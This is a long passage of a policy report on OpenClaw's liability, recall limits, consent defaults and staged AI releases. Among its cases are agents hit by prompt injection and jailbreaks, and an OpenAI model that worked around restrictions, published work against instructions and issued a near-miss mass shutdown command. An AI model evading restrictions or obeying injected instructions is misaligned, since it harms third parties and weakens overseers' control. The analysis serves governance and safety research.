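OpenAI both built and ran the agents in that case. With OpenClaw, different people usually fill those roles, and each can blame the others. The framework's developers supply the software "as is" under a licence that disclaims liability for damage. This makes it hard for users to recover their losses, although consumer law may limit the disclaimer's effect. The licence generally does not bind third parties, because they never accepted it, but they would still have to show that the developers owed them a duty of care and breached it. That is difficult when the developers never knew what the agent was doing.

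Lawsuits are a poor remedy for harms that are small or hard to trace, even if there are many such harms. The user is often the easiest party to blame, because they chose the agent's permissions and gave the order. But the person removed from the gym's waiting list would spend far more on a lawyer than their place on the list was worth. To sue, Shambaugh would first have to identify an anonymous operator, and a court might treat some of the agent's insults as opinion, which defamation law usually protects.

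A model's supplier has more money than most users and can refuse to serve an agent that misbehaves, but it can fairly say that it did not choose the agent's tools or write the agent's personality file. The supplier's responsibility is clearer when its model does something that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped regardless of the agent framework.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and this exemption probably covers the OpenClaw Foundation's free releases. A company that builds OpenClaw into a paid product can still be liable for defects in OpenClaw.

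Even without the exemption, the Directive covers only injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. A European in Yue's position might have a claim against a commercial supplier if the lost emails were private and impossible to restore. A lost place on a waiting list would not qualify, nor would a damaged reputation unless it led to a medically recognised psychological injury.

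Victims whom the Directive doesn't cover depend on national laws, most of which require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some of these claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about renewed calls for such a law.

American legislators have proposed legislation to help third parties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for them to sue AI developers. According to Transformer's survey *The strongest AI bills yet*, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. On that description, the person at the gym might have a claim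 against the model's supplier. But OpenClaw is a framework, not a model, so its maintainers might not be liable. In Shambaugh's case, a supplier could also argue that the result was not wholly unintended, because an operator who tells an agent to push back has partly intended it.

### Why an open release cannot be recalled

Compensation matters more when nobody can stop the harm from continuing. OpenClaw's maintainers have no legal or technical means of recalling it. Its licence has no end date and no clause for withdrawing permission from people who already have the code. Taking down the project's pages would not affect existing copies.

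A remote off switch would not solve the problem. Any programmer could delete it from an open framework's code, and owners who distrusted the maintainers would have a good reason to do so. An attacker who gained control of the switch could also shut down every agent that still had it.

Fixes spread only as fast as owners install them. If 400,000 machines run a faulty version and owners update half of the remaining machines each month, 6,250 will still have the fault after six months. The real number could be much higher, because the last owners to update include those who have forgotten that the agent is running. People who email these owners cannot install the update for them.

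A marketplace can stop offering a dangerous skill, but it cannot delete the copies that owners have already saved. In the example of the two missing months of testing, a company that hosts its agent could withdraw it as soon as the first victims came forward. The maintainers of an open framework could not recall the copies already downloaded, so they have more reason to do the extra testing before release.

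## Informed consent

Harm is easier to justify when it falls on people who accepted the risk. Doctors and researchers have a demanding standard for this, called informed consent, which requires that people be told the risk, understand it, agree freely and be able to withdraw. These conditions are met to a fair extent for owners of OpenClaw agents, but hardly at all for the people those agents deal with.

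### What the installer discloses

A first-time user of OpenClaw's command-line installer sees a blunt security warning. In an early version, the maintainers called OpenClaw a hobby project in beta and said that it could read files and run actions, and that "a bad prompt can trick it into doing unsafe things". They advised anyone uncomfortable with security hardening and access control not to run it. The warning ended with a question whose preselected answer was "No", so a user who pressed Enter without reading would cancel the installation.

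At first, the closing question required users to accept the statement "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky". The maintainers then reworded it so that users confirmed that OpenClaw is personal by default and that sharing it requires "lock-down". Someone who planned to use the agent alone could truthfully agree to that without accepting any risk to their own files. According to OpenClaw's *Onboarding reference*, a later guide, users now confirm that agents are powerful and that full system access is risky. Anyone who installs the software with a script can accept the risk by adding a short option to the command. A person who gets an agent that a friend or colleague set up this way may never see the warning.

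The Mac app's set-up shows more concretely what the agent can reach, with separate requests for access to the screen, microphone, camera and location, among other things (OpenClaw, *Onboarding (macOS app)*). But some risks are easy to miss. IMDA, the Singaporean authority, points out that an agent may send files and emails to the company that hosts its model without the owner realising. The installer also stores the keys to the owner's model account in plain text by default. Meller (2026), who works for 1Password, a company that sells a way to protect such keys, warns in *It's incredible. It's terrifying. It's OpenClaw* that a thief who copied them along with the agent's memory files could impersonate the owner convincingly.

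The documentation has also become more reassuring. An earlier security page described OpenClaw as "both a product and an experiment" and warned that no set-up is perfectly secure. The newer page opens by telling owners who keep the default settings that they are "in good shape". The maintainers had fixed hundreds of flaws in the meantime, so some added confidence is reasonable. But the sandbox is still off by default, and someone who reads only the opening would understand the risk less well than a reader of the earlier page.

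### What users understand

Even people who read the warnings may not know what they have allowed. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more. The practitioners best understood what they could see and review, such as changed files and logs. They were less sure how the agent made decisions, what data it used and what else it did that they couldn't see. Most interviewees used agents every day, so owners without a technical background probably understand less.

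A permission prompt could help because it lets users approve or reject a specific action just before the agent takes it. But people may stop reading prompts that appear dozens of times a day. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post about its programming agent, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many click without reviewing the command. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users who approved 97% of requests without looking would produce the same rate, but would approve 97% of the harmful requests.

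To tell these cases apart, researchers need requests that they already know to be excessive. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) simulated a day in which an assistant took 18 actions while sorting an inbox, getting its user to the airport and finishing travel plans. One group of participants allowed or denied every action, a second decided only when an automated reviewer was unsure, and a third wrote standing rules before the day began. Among the 113 participants, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. The participants had nothing of their own at stake and may have been less careful than real owners. Still, the result weakens the case for consent at installation, because an owner who chooses permissions on the first day is also writing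 rules for situations they have not yet seen.

People may also object to an action that follows from their own request. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, which none of them had used before. In one task, the students told the agent to draft and send an email to a professor, yet they rated their desire for it to ask first at an average of 4.65 out of 5. Trust also fell most sharply in this task, to 3.10. Checking which assignment file to submit had higher stakes but caused no such drop, apparently because the students could verify the answer themselves. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for a user's regret about what an agent did on their behalf, even when it did the job well. The study was small, but it suggests that agreement to a goal should not be taken as agreement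 to each step that other people will see.

### Defaults and free choice

Installing OpenClaw is voluntary, and owners can set tighter limits on the agent if they know the option exists. By default, the agent runs commands on the owner's machine without asking. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a single command switches to a "cautious" setting, in which the agent must ask before running anything that is not on an approved list. If the owner answers "always allow", the approval covers only the same command in the same folder.

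IMDA's guidance of 14 May 2026 focuses on owners who don't know how much access they have granted. It accepts that an assistant needs broad access to be useful, but says that granting it "should be an intentional decision" rather than the result of overlooked defaults. It advises individuals to keep OpenClaw away from financial transactions, sensitive personal data and their main computer. It also recommends that the system itself enforce approval for irreversible actions, because a model may not retain a written instruction to ask.

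Steinberger told other critics that OpenClaw is "built for one trusted person per agent". People who share an agent share its access to tools, which he calls "the design, not a hidden auth bug". The documentation supports him. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains this assumption at length and advises owners to expect somebody to manipulate the model, so an owner who lets a whole office give orders to one agent has ignored clear advice.

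But this reply doesn't answer IMDA's point about defaults, which also affect people who use OpenClaw exactly as Steinberger intends. He complained that *Agents of Chaos* presented a setup with broad command-line access and no sandbox as what ordinary users get. The researchers had switched off other safeguards, but an ordinary owner's agent does have that access, and no sandbox, by default.

People tend to keep defaults. Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out, and found that participation rose from 49% to 86%. Employees could join or decline under either rule, so whether they participated was weak evidence of what they had decided. An unchanged setting in OpenClaw is also weak evidence that its owner accepted the risk.

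People come to care about some of the settings they might overlook at first. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described their own use of OpenClaw. Their concerns clustered around the conditions they had set for the agent, such as what it could access, how much it could spend and when it had to ask permission. Users were satisfied in 67.7% of posts about how well it did its tasks, but in only 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. People seldom write about a risk unless it worries them, so the second figure does not measure how risky OpenClaw is. It does suggest that many owners discover what they wanted from the settings only after using the agent.

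The maintainers have been testing a middle way. In "auto" mode, a second model reviews commands that are not on the approved list, allows those it considers low-risk and refers the rest to the owner. They called it the best fit for businesses, but added in OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, "We are not changing the default today." ("YOLO", short for "you only live once", is their name for running commands without approval.)

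OpenClaw's *Onboarding redesign* describes a planned set-up process that opens with a question with two answers. "Full access", marked as recommended, lets the software search the computer for AI accounts and other useful data without asking again. "Ask first" requires the owner's permission before any search. This would make the choice clearer than a setting that users have to find in a manual, though the recommendation would also steer them towards full access. But to find the user's installed apps, the maintainers chose a "magical scan with kill switch, not consent-first", which means that the software looks first and the user can object afterwards.

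### What withdrawal can undo

An owner can stop using OpenClaw at any time. OpenClaw's *Uninstall* page gives the commands for removing the program, its data and the background service that keeps the agent running. The service can keep running after the main program is removed, so the page also covers that case. Without those instructions, a person who only deleted the app might believe they had withdrawn while their agent continued to read their messages.

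The instructions do not cover the access that the owner granted to outside accounts. In its guide for people trying OpenClaw at a company event, NVIDIA tells them to remove the software and revoke every credential, key and account permission they gave it. Otherwise, a thief who has copied a key can keep using it after the owner uninstalls OpenClaw. Withdrawal does much more to limit future harm than to reverse past harm, because the owner cannot take back emails the agent has sent or text a model supplier has received.

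### Why research rules do not settle the matter

In February 2026, the Georgetown researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer advised the average user to stay away from OpenClaw unless they wanted to be the subject of security research, Goldman reported. Participants in a formal study would have more protection. A university ethics board approved the study by Pochampally and colleagues before 20 students used OpenClaw for 25 to 30 minutes. The students gave informed consent, received $20, could leave at any time, and worked with invented documents and a test email account. An ordinary owner might answer one question and then connect the same software to years of real correspondence.

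American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report. A national commission published it in 1979 after the Tuskegee scandal, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The report sets out three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to seek consent and to protect people who cannot give it. Beneficence requires them to reduce harm and increase benefits, and justice requires them to share the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The Common Rule turns these principles into regulations for research that the US government funds or conducts.

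Neither the Common Rule nor the Belmont Report was written for product launches. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Steinberger released OpenClaw because he enjoyed building it, collected no systematic data about its users and needed no federal grant. The Belmont Report says that trying something untested is not in itself research, but it adds that radically new procedures should be formally studied at an early stage to find out whether they are safe and effective. This advice was meant for medicine, but it would suit open agents well.

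Under the definition, a university needs ethical approval to give an agent to 200 people and measure what goes wrong, but a programmer can give it to 200,000 without approval if they measure nothing. The programmer therefore has fewer duties to the people at risk, even though they learn less from the release. The rules also forbid consent forms that waive subjects' right to sue for negligence, whereas OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability.

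Two experiments on social media users show how much can depend on who runs a study. In January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week, hiding some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote more negatively themselves, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positively, though the effects were tiny. When Facebook and two academics published the results in 2014, many people were angry that no one had asked the users.

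The paper relied on users' agreement to Facebook's data policy, which did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University's ethics board decided it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had collected the data and the academics had seen only the results. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent, but noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

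An ethics committee reviewed the University of Zurich's experiment on whether AI could change people's minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experiences, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers also used software to infer users' age, sex and politics from their past posts and tailor the arguments to them. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

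Ethical review does not guarantee consent. Facebook had no duty to conduct a review, but that did not make its users feel fairly treated. Calling a deployment an experiment does not help third parties either. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh reportedly described it as a social experiment, but no ethics board had reviewed it.

### Meyer's defence of open trials

The legal scholar and bioethicist Michelle Meyer has given the best defence of companies that experiment on their users. Before its trial, Facebook already decided which posts everyone saw, using a formula whose emotional effects it did not know. Some people feared that friends' good news made users miserable, and others feared that gloomy posts did, so any formula might have harmed somebody. Facebook tried two changes on some users for a week and learned something about a risk it was already imposing on all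 of them. Meyer argues that people who condemn the trial but accept the untested formula suffer from an "A/B illusion", named after the A/B tests companies use to compare two versions of a product. If the public punishes only companies that test openly, companies have a reason to stop testing or to keep the results secret.

Meyer and colleagues later found evidence of this attitude in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital wanted doctors to follow safety steps and could print the steps on the doctors' badges or on a poster. People generally accepted either plan for all patients, but many objected to assigning patients at random to find out which worked better. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn disagree that people dislike experiments as such. In their studies of corporate experiments, participants rated a test about as acceptable as the worse of the two policies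 it compared. Meyer's group responded with studies that had each participant judge both policies and the trial, and again found people who approved of each policy but objected to comparing them. The aversion seems real but probably varies a lot from case to case.

Her argument would justify some experiments on agents. Suppose OpenClaw's maintainers can't tell whether a prompt before each deletion prevents losses or just trains owners to click "yes". If having the prompt and omitting it would both be acceptable defaults, giving each version to half of a group of willing owners is no worse than choosing one for everybody, and the maintainers would learn far more. They would need to tell the owners what they were measuring, which would also avoid the secrecy that people disliked about Facebook's study.

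But Meyer's defence assumes that both options would be acceptable without a trial. It works poorly for the Zurich experiment, since a forum that banned undisclosed AI would not have accepted bots posing as rape victims outside an experiment either. It also can't justify the release of OpenClaw, because the dispute is about whether an untested agent should be released to everyone. If a release is going ahead anyway, Meyer's argument is a strong reason to measure its effects.

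### Van de Poel's conditions for experiments on society

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits reliably. Introducing such a technology into society is a social experiment, whatever its makers intend. Individual consent alone cannot justify the experiment, because nobody can fully inform people about unknown risks, and because requiring everyone affected to agree would let one person stop a project that benefits thousands. He therefore proposes 16 conditions that cover consent among other concerns. The table applies 11 of them to OpenClaw.

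| Condition | How OpenClaw's release compares | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn | Wide use showed how real thieves behave; code review could have found many other flaws | Partly |
| Monitoring of risks | Maintainers receive reports but cannot observe ordinary use | Mostly not |
| Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Maintainers publish fixes but cannot stop existing copies | Adapt only |
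| Containment of risks | A sandbox and approval prompts exist, but are off by default | Weakly |
| Deliberate scaling up | Anyone could download it from the start | No |
| Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Many people find it useful, and it is free | Yes |
| Informed subjects | Owners see warnings; third parties do not | In part, for owners |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Nobody sought it | No |
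| Subjects' influence over the experiment | Anyone can propose changes, but this mostly helps programmers | Partly |
| Freedom to withdraw | Owners can uninstall it; third parties have nothing to uninstall | Mostly, for owners |
| Reversal of harm, or compensation | Owners can restore some deleted files; nobody can undo a leak, and few victims could win a claim | Rarely |

OpenClaw clearly meets only the condition about benefits. A defender could object that the list assumes the experimenter is in control. In November 2025 Steinberger was sharing a weekend project, and it would have been absurd to expect him to ask a parliament for permission. Two months later his software was famous, and he could no longer decide how many people used it.

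This is a good objection to blaming Steinberger for the speed of adoption. It applies less to the conditions the maintainers could still meet once OpenClaw became popular. They controlled the default settings in each new version and the rules of ClawHub, and they could have asked willing owners to share records of failures. The objection is also a reason for anyone planning to publish an open agent to think about these conditions early, since some become impossible to meet after the first popular release.

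Van de Poel's condition about democratic approval is the hardest to apply. Requiring a government to approve every agent framework would burden thousands of harmless projects to catch the few that become popular, but waiting until a framework has a million users would leave it too late to withdraw. It might be more practical for legislators to set general limits in advance, such as which actions always require a human's approval, and let programmers publish anything within those limits.

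### Substitutes for the consent of third parties

An agent's owner can't reasonably ask everyone the agent might affect for consent. Suppose an inbox contains messages from 500 people, and each has an independent 99% chance of agreeing to let an agent read theirs. The chance that all 500 agree is 0.7%. Requiring unanimous consent would in effect ban agents from reading email, even though almost everyone in the example would allow it. Many people already accept that email companies scan their messages for spam.

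Under the Common Rule, an ethics board can waive consent if, among other conditions, a study could not practicably be done otherwise and involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk people meet in daily life. By this standard, an agent could sort a friend's email without the friend's consent, but could not forward it to a stranger, publish claims about a named person or cancel somebody's booking. A human would have to approve those actions, and the framework would need to enforce this regardless of the model's output. The owner's approval would not amount to the third party's consent, but at least one person would have considered the harm beforehand.

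An agent can also identify itself to the people it contacts. Meller recounts an anecdote about an OpenClaw agent that failed to book a restaurant online, obtained voice software and made the reservation by telephone. A restaurant employee who knows that the caller is an AI can ask to speak to its owner or refuse the booking. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act as adopted requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Open-source software is not exempt from this duty. But the duty falls on providers, so it would probably not stop a private owner from telling an agent to pose as a human. A label is also of limited use unless it includes a way to reach whoever is responsible, because a victim who knows only that an AI wrote an insulting message does not know where to complain.

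Once people can recognise an agent, they need a way to refuse it. Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, though visitors can ignore it. Communities can also refuse on behalf of their members, as Change My View did by banning undisclosed AI comments. In emergency medicine, American rules sometimes let researchers test treatments on unconscious patients who cannot consent, but the researchers must first consult the community from which the patients will come. Anyone who wants to send agents into a forum could likewise ask its moderators first. Communities would still need technical means of blocking agents sent by people who ignore the rules.

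Labels and refusals don't protect people whose old messages an agent reads without contacting them. Their main protections are limits on what the agent may do with the messages and compensation if something goes wrong. A fund could pay victims without requiring a lawsuit or proof of fault. The United States compensates people injured by certain vaccines this way, with a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If model suppliers collected 10 cents a month for each of 400,000 agents, a similar fund would receive $480,000 a year. That could pay many small claims, but one large leak might exhaust it, and people who never discover that an agent exposed their messages would not know to claim.

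## Staged release

OpenClaw's release did not meet van de Poel's condition of deliberate scaling up, because anyone could download the software from the start. In a staged release, a developer widens access or permissions in steps, and takes each step only if the last one went well enough. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a looser version, in which the developer spreads the stages over a period fixed in advance and uses the time between them to watch for misuse and study possible harms. A timetable protects people only if somebody can still halt it, so before the first stage the developer has to decide who gets access, what the agent may do, what to watch, and on what results to open the next stage or stop the release.

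### A plan in four stages

Suppose a company builds an agent to read and answer email, and expects each user to give it ten tasks a day. The company defines a serious failure as an action that the owner did not want and cannot undo, such as sending a private document to a stranger. It also counts bad actions that the agent only proposes, to see what the agent would do with more freedom before granting it. A task is clean if the company detects no serious failure in it.

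| Stage | Who has access | What the agent may do | Tasks a day | Failures the company catches | Clean tasks needed to open the next stage | Shortest duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 employees | Read email and draft replies | 300 | All | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 2 | 300 volunteers | Send a reply after the owner approves it | 3,000 | Half | 60,000 | 20 days |
| 3 | 3,000 people from a waiting list | Reply to known contacts without asking | 30,000 | Half | 600,000 | 20 days |
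| 4 | Anyone, perhaps 30,000 people at first | Write to strangers without asking | 300,000 | Half | No further stage | Open-ended |

If 3,000 tasks produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. This works in stage 1 because reviewers read every log. Later stages produce too many logs to read, so the company relies on a monitor, which catches half of the failures the company plants to test it. The company therefore needs 6,000 tasks with no detected failures to support the same bound with the same confidence.

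Each gate is ten times stricter than the one before, because the next stage has ten times as many tasks. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would cause three failures a day in stage 2, as would one in 10,000 in stage 3 and one in 100,000 in stage 4. If three a day is too many, the company needs stricter gates or smaller steps.

If the agent's true failure rate is one in 2,000 tasks, it has a 22% chance of passing the first gate by luck. In stage 2, the company would take a little over a day on average to catch a failure, and about two would have happened by then. The chance of the agent also passing the second gate is less than one in a million. If the company had released the agent to everyone at once, it would have caused 150 failures a day.

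When the company catches a serious failure, it stops admitting users, withdraws the permission involved and looks for the cause. After the repair, the count of clean tasks restarts from zero, because the old tasks tested a different agent. The company should not restart the count without a repair, because with enough attempts an unrepaired agent would pass a gate meant to stop it. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks will eventually complete 3,000 clean tasks in a row, which takes about 64 days on average at 300 tasks a day.

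A gate that allows no failures can also stop a good agent. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the rate the first gate allows, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tasks. The company could instead run 4,750 tasks and allow one failure. This gives the same protection against a bad agent and lets the good one through 92% of the time. The company has to choose between these rules before the stage begins, or it may pick whichever one the result satisfies.

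Each step of this plan changes both the users and the permissions, so if failures increase, the company will not know which change was responsible. Changing one at a time would take longer but avoid this problem. Clean tasks also reveal little about attacks that nobody has tried yet, so each gate needs a second test in which skilled people try to hijack the agent.

### What GPT-2 showed

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is the best-known early case of staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and larger ones in May, August and November. Meanwhile, it gave four research groups early access and monitored websites and forums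 where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns.

The delay produced some useful knowledge. Researchers at Cornell University found that people judged hand-picked fake news from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time. The rate for the two largest versions was around 75%, similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the largest version's text with about 95% accuracy. The company also found people discussing misuse on the forums, but nobody with both a plan and the skill to carry it out. Students at two universities had also replicated GPT-2, which weakened the case for holding the rest back.

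OpenAI had no numerical pass mark for these checks. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that forum monitoring could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals. Because anyone could keep a published version, a bad result in May could have stopped the August release but not undone the February one.

People still disagree about whether the caution was necessary. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that many researchers at the time thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In 2025 OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked the company.

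The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle this, because we would expect it if GPT-2 was never dangerous and also if the delay gave people time to prepare. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The research on credibility and detection supports Brundage's claim that people learned something from the stages, but it doesn't show that what they learned was worth a nine-month delay.

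### Anthropic's browser agent

In August 2025 Anthropic began piloting an agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the Chrome browser. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company invited 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan and looked for people whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Users chose which sites the agent could visit. The agent asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites.

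Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 prompt injection tests covering 29 kinds of attack. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted, and the agent deleted them without checking. The safeguards reduced the success rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields invisible to people, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

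One attack in nine still worked, so Anthropic did not yet offer the agent to everyone. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) wrote that he expected browser agents of this type to be "fatally flawed", but he credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

| Date | Who could use the agent | Attack success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
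| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with the best model, on a new test |
| August 2026 | Everyone on a paid plan | 0% to 0.3% with recent models, on a harder test |

The rates in the table come from three different tests, so they do not measure the improvement directly. The November test used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each setting. On that test, the older model Sonnet 4 with the original safeguards let 10.7% of attacks through. New safeguards reduced this to 2.0%, and also switching to the newer Opus 4.5 reduced it to 1.4%, so most of the gain came from the safeguards. Anthropic warned that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk. At 1.4%, an agent that met 50 independent attacks would have about an even chance of falling for at least one.

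By August 2026 no attack in the original test succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, so the company replaced it with a test that used stronger attacks from professional testers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 16.7% of these attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards from November 2025, compared with 17.6% without them, so the safeguards barely helped. An agent that looked fairly safe when Anthropic opened the second stage would have failed about one in six of the attacks that testers were using nine months later. Developers who use attack tests to decide when to expand a release need new attacks at every stage, and they have to keep testing after the last stage.

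The results also come from tests rather than from the pilot. Anthropic monitors real use for attacks and adds those it finds to the library it trains its models on, but it does not explain in its announcements how many came from the pilot or what happened to the 1,000 users. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the pilot contributed. The model also changed between stages, so a clean record in one stage was only indirect evidence about the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, made a similar point to Nolan: learning from deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes only a little.

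In the last stage, the browser agent could also act without asking permission, while a second model checked each action. Anthropic had separately introduced this permission in stages in Claude Code, its programming agent. Users could opt in at first, and from 14 August 2026 it was the default on most individual and team plans. Large organisations had longer to review it.

Unusually, Anthropic set a clear standard for this step: the automatic check should be at least as safe as an average user approving each action. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The check clearly passed, but the standard was low, since a check can be much safer than an inattentive user and still let through one dangerous command in nine.

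### OpenAI's pause

In 2026, OpenAI first released a long-running model only to its own staff. The model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, but it also worked around restrictions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and restored limited access after the safeguards did better on replays of the original failures.

On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. It had deliberately made the first version of the monitor too cautious and was adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

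This sequence follows the plan above quite closely. A small group encountered the failures, and OpenAI switched off the model and tested the repair before restoring anyone's access. But OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed or what result would have kept the model switched off. Because the model behaves somewhat randomly, it may have misbehaved less in some replays by chance.

OpenAI rated every action that the safeguards missed as low severity. In one case, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it took effect. It is better to rate a near miss by the damage it could have done, because a developer that rates it by the actual damage will pass an agent that was only lucky.

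The effects also reached outside the company during the first stage, because the model published work on a public site against instructions. Limiting who can use an agent does little to protect third parties unless the developer also limits what the agent can access.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of what people might do with its exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before criminals had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares this approach to the one OpenAI took with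 GPT-2.

The restriction failed on the day of the announcement, when a few members of a private online forum got into the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find the model. They reportedly did not use it for attacks, but they still had access two weeks later. The image generator Stable Diffusion had a worse leak in 2022, 12 days into its own staged release, because people obtained copies of the model itself. Nobody could retrieve those copies, while Anthropic could still cut off its unauthorized users.

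By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also searched over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated serious and confirmed that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Repair was much slower. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had told them about.

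In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the small number of repairs strange and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. Anthropic explained that software projects usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published, that some repairs may have escaped Anthropic's notice, and that maintainers were overloaded. These reasons are plausible, but Schneier's objection applies to any staged release in which only the developer sees the evidence.

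On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release needed safeguards it had "yet to develop". One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were strong enough. Fable 5 was a newer model of the same class, with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they detect one, a weaker model answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Only the selected organisations received Mythos 5, a version without some of these limits.

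Anthropic had evidence for its decision. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Because Anthropic had never published the standard its safeguards had to meet, nobody outside the company could judge whether the safeguards had improved enough that week to meet it or Anthropic had changed the standard.

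Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique revealed nothing dangerous, because weaker public models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

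The episode shows why a stopping rule should exist in advance. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic began drafting one with other companies only after the suspension. The most capable version has stayed in its early stage, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a later model, Mythos 5.1, as still limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

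### What an open project can stage

OpenClaw's maintainers cannot choose who uses it, but they can limit what a new copy does by default. According to *npm openclaw 2026.3.2*, the notes for a March 2026 release, new local installations started with a set of messaging tools, and owners had to switch on the broader coding and system-control tools. This stages the agent's permissions, with the owner deciding when to enable more tools. The change did not affect existing installations, and OpenClaw still left the sandbox off by default.

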